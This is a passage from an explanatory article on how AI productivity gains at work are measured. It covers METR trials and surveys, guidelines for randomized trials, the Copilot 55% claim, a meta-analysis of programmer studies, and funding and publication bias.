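The success rate also depends on which tasks people choose to hand over. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents never improved. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better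 models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

A set task removes this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot has a proper comparison group, but that group used an older model instead of no AI, and the pilot covered only one task.

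### What trials can't reach

Unlike controlled trials, methods without a comparison group don't require anyone to stop using AI. METR's late-2025 trial lost many of the keenest AI users because of this requirement, whereas half the respondents to METR's survey regularly used Claude Code. A survey is also cheap to repeat when a new model appears. Trials become more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay people for the growing number of extra hours the work takes without it.

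Surveys usually show larger gains than trials, but newer tools may explain part of the difference. METR points out that most of the relevant trials tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared reported and measured gains for the same people. That trial's result can't be used to correct other surveys, because it covered only 16 developers using tools that are now out of date.

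Even biased figures can show a trend if the bias stays the same. Anthropic recommends its estimates mainly for comparing tasks and tracking changes over time. METR's respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, but they gave both answers in the same sitting, so they estimated the 2025 figure from memory. METR wants to question the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they report later. It also suggests asking managers, who may judge their staff's gains more realistically than the staff do.

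### One sentence for every result

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for planning, running and reporting trials. It also gives a fill-in-the-blank sentence that researchers should be able to use for any result. The blanks are for the people and the task, the AI access the researchers assigned, the size of the change and its confidence interval, the outcome, the alternative used for comparison, and the length of the study. The sentence ends with a warning that wider claims need more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this sentence probably goes further than its evidence.

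The most repeated claim about AI at work is that GitHub Copilot makes programmers 55% faster. In this form it reads:

In a 2022 trial, freelance programmers each wrote one small web server in JavaScript. Among those who finished, being assigned GitHub Copilot reduced the time taken by an estimated 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%), compared with programmers who had web search and forums but no Copilot. Claims about other programmers, tasks or tools need more evidence.

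The short version of the claim omits the task, what Copilot was compared with, and the wide confidence interval, which runs from saving about a fifth of the time to saving nearly all of it. It also omits that 25 of the 95 people hired never finished, 10 of them with Copilot and 15 without. The average times compare only the people who finished, and finishing wasn't randomly assigned.

Claude's 80% doesn't fit the sentence at all, because nobody assigned anyone to use Claude or to do without it. The closest accurate version is:

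Claude estimated that tasks in 100,000 conversations people chose to have with it took 80% less time than a professional would have needed without AI. The estimate leaves out any time users spent outside the chat.

The claim no longer uses the word "caused", and it now relies on Claude's estimates of what would have happened without AI. The large sample makes the average of those estimates very precise, but not more accurate.

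Some of the guidelines would change how researchers report many trials of AI at work. Researchers should report blinding separately for each role and say when it was impossible. They should give the effect of assignment as the main result and the effect of use as a secondary check. At Microsoft, the 3.9% figure from the first 29 weeks would then have come before the 22% figure.

The third is a stricter threshold for evidence. Researchers usually call a result significant if a useless tool would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. For new claims about AI, the guidelines lower this to 0.5%. Suppose researchers test 100 tools, of which 10 work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a tool that works:

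| Threshold | Working tools detected | Useless tools that pass | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 0.45 | 5% |

Under the stricter threshold, each trial needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The pooled 26% effect from the licence lotteries has a p-value of about 0.01, and METR's 19% slowdown has one of about 0.03, so both would count as suggestive.

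That requirement is hard to meet when workers already refuse to join a control group. The guidelines also depend heavily on one another, so a small team can't easily adopt only some of them. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice or measured whether trials that follow it are more reliable. The framework's individual parts come from medicine, economics and psychology, where they have been used for decades.

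### Why studies of programmers disagree

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 results from 14 studies of programmers' productivity, leaving out any that relied on self-reports. On average, AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.58), which would move a typical programmer from the 50th to about the 63rd percentile.

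The studies disagreed far more than chance would allow. The published spread implies that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 1.3, so the average is a poor prediction for any one company. Maier and colleagues looked for features that could explain the spread, and found only one that clearly did:

| Setting | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 |
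| Companies | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 |

Setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies, and only the laboratory gain was clearly different from zero. Randomized studies did not differ detectably from the others. This doesn't show that randomization is unimportant, because a difference is easy to miss with only 14 studies, four of them not randomized. Studies with a lower risk of bias found a gain of 0.08, against 0.50 for the rest, but this difference could be due to chance.

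"Setting" covers several differences between studies. Laboratory studies usually time a short set task, while studies of real projects often count commits over weeks or months. Output also varies more in ordinary work, which shrinks a gain measured in standard deviations. Suppose a tool raises output by 20% everywhere. If the standard deviation is 40% of average output on a set task and 100% in ordinary weekly work, the gain is 0.5 standard deviations on the task and 0.2 in ordinary work. Some of the drop from 0.73 to 0.19 could therefore occur even if AI helped equally in both settings.

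Study design mattered at least as much in the 11 results on students learning to program. Students who had studied with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than the others when they could use it in the exam, and 0.06 lower when they couldn't. Whether the exam allowed AI explained about 45% of the variation.

Maier and colleagues also found that the pooled gain stayed about the same as they added newer studies. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. This is weak evidence about current AI, because their search for studies ended in December 2025 and few of the studies tested agents.

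### Who pays and who can publish

The companies that sell AI tools have paid for or supplied much of the evidence about those tools. Microsoft's researchers worked on several studies of Microsoft's tools, and Anthropic used its own model to judge its own product in its study of chat logs. A funder can influence a result without falsifying anything, by choosing a task that suits the tool, a weak baseline or a flattering outcome. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to disclose free access to a model as well as money, and to say who made the final decisions about the design and publication.

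METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a set of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR's only comparison was with Anthropic's own past, and the company changed in other ways over those months.

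METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on missing evidence. Readers therefore know what they can't check, but they still have to trust METR's judgment.

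A company can also decline to publish. Suppose ten companies each test a useless tool, and each trial has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If only the company with the best result announces it, the announced gain will average about 15%. Maier and colleagues found that smaller studies reported larger gains, a warning sign of such missing results. A second test found no gap where unpublished studies would have been. Small studies are often laboratory studies, so their larger gains may come from the setting.

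*Preregistration* makes selective reporting and unreported trials easier to spot. Researchers publish their main outcome and method of analysis in a registry before they collect data. Without this, a team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless tool has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the 5% threshold, and about a 10% chance with the stricter 0.5% threshold. An entry written after a trial has ended, as with the licence lotteries, doesn't protect against this. Outsiders can also see from the registry that a trial exists, so if a company registers ten trials and reports one, the other nine remain listed without results.
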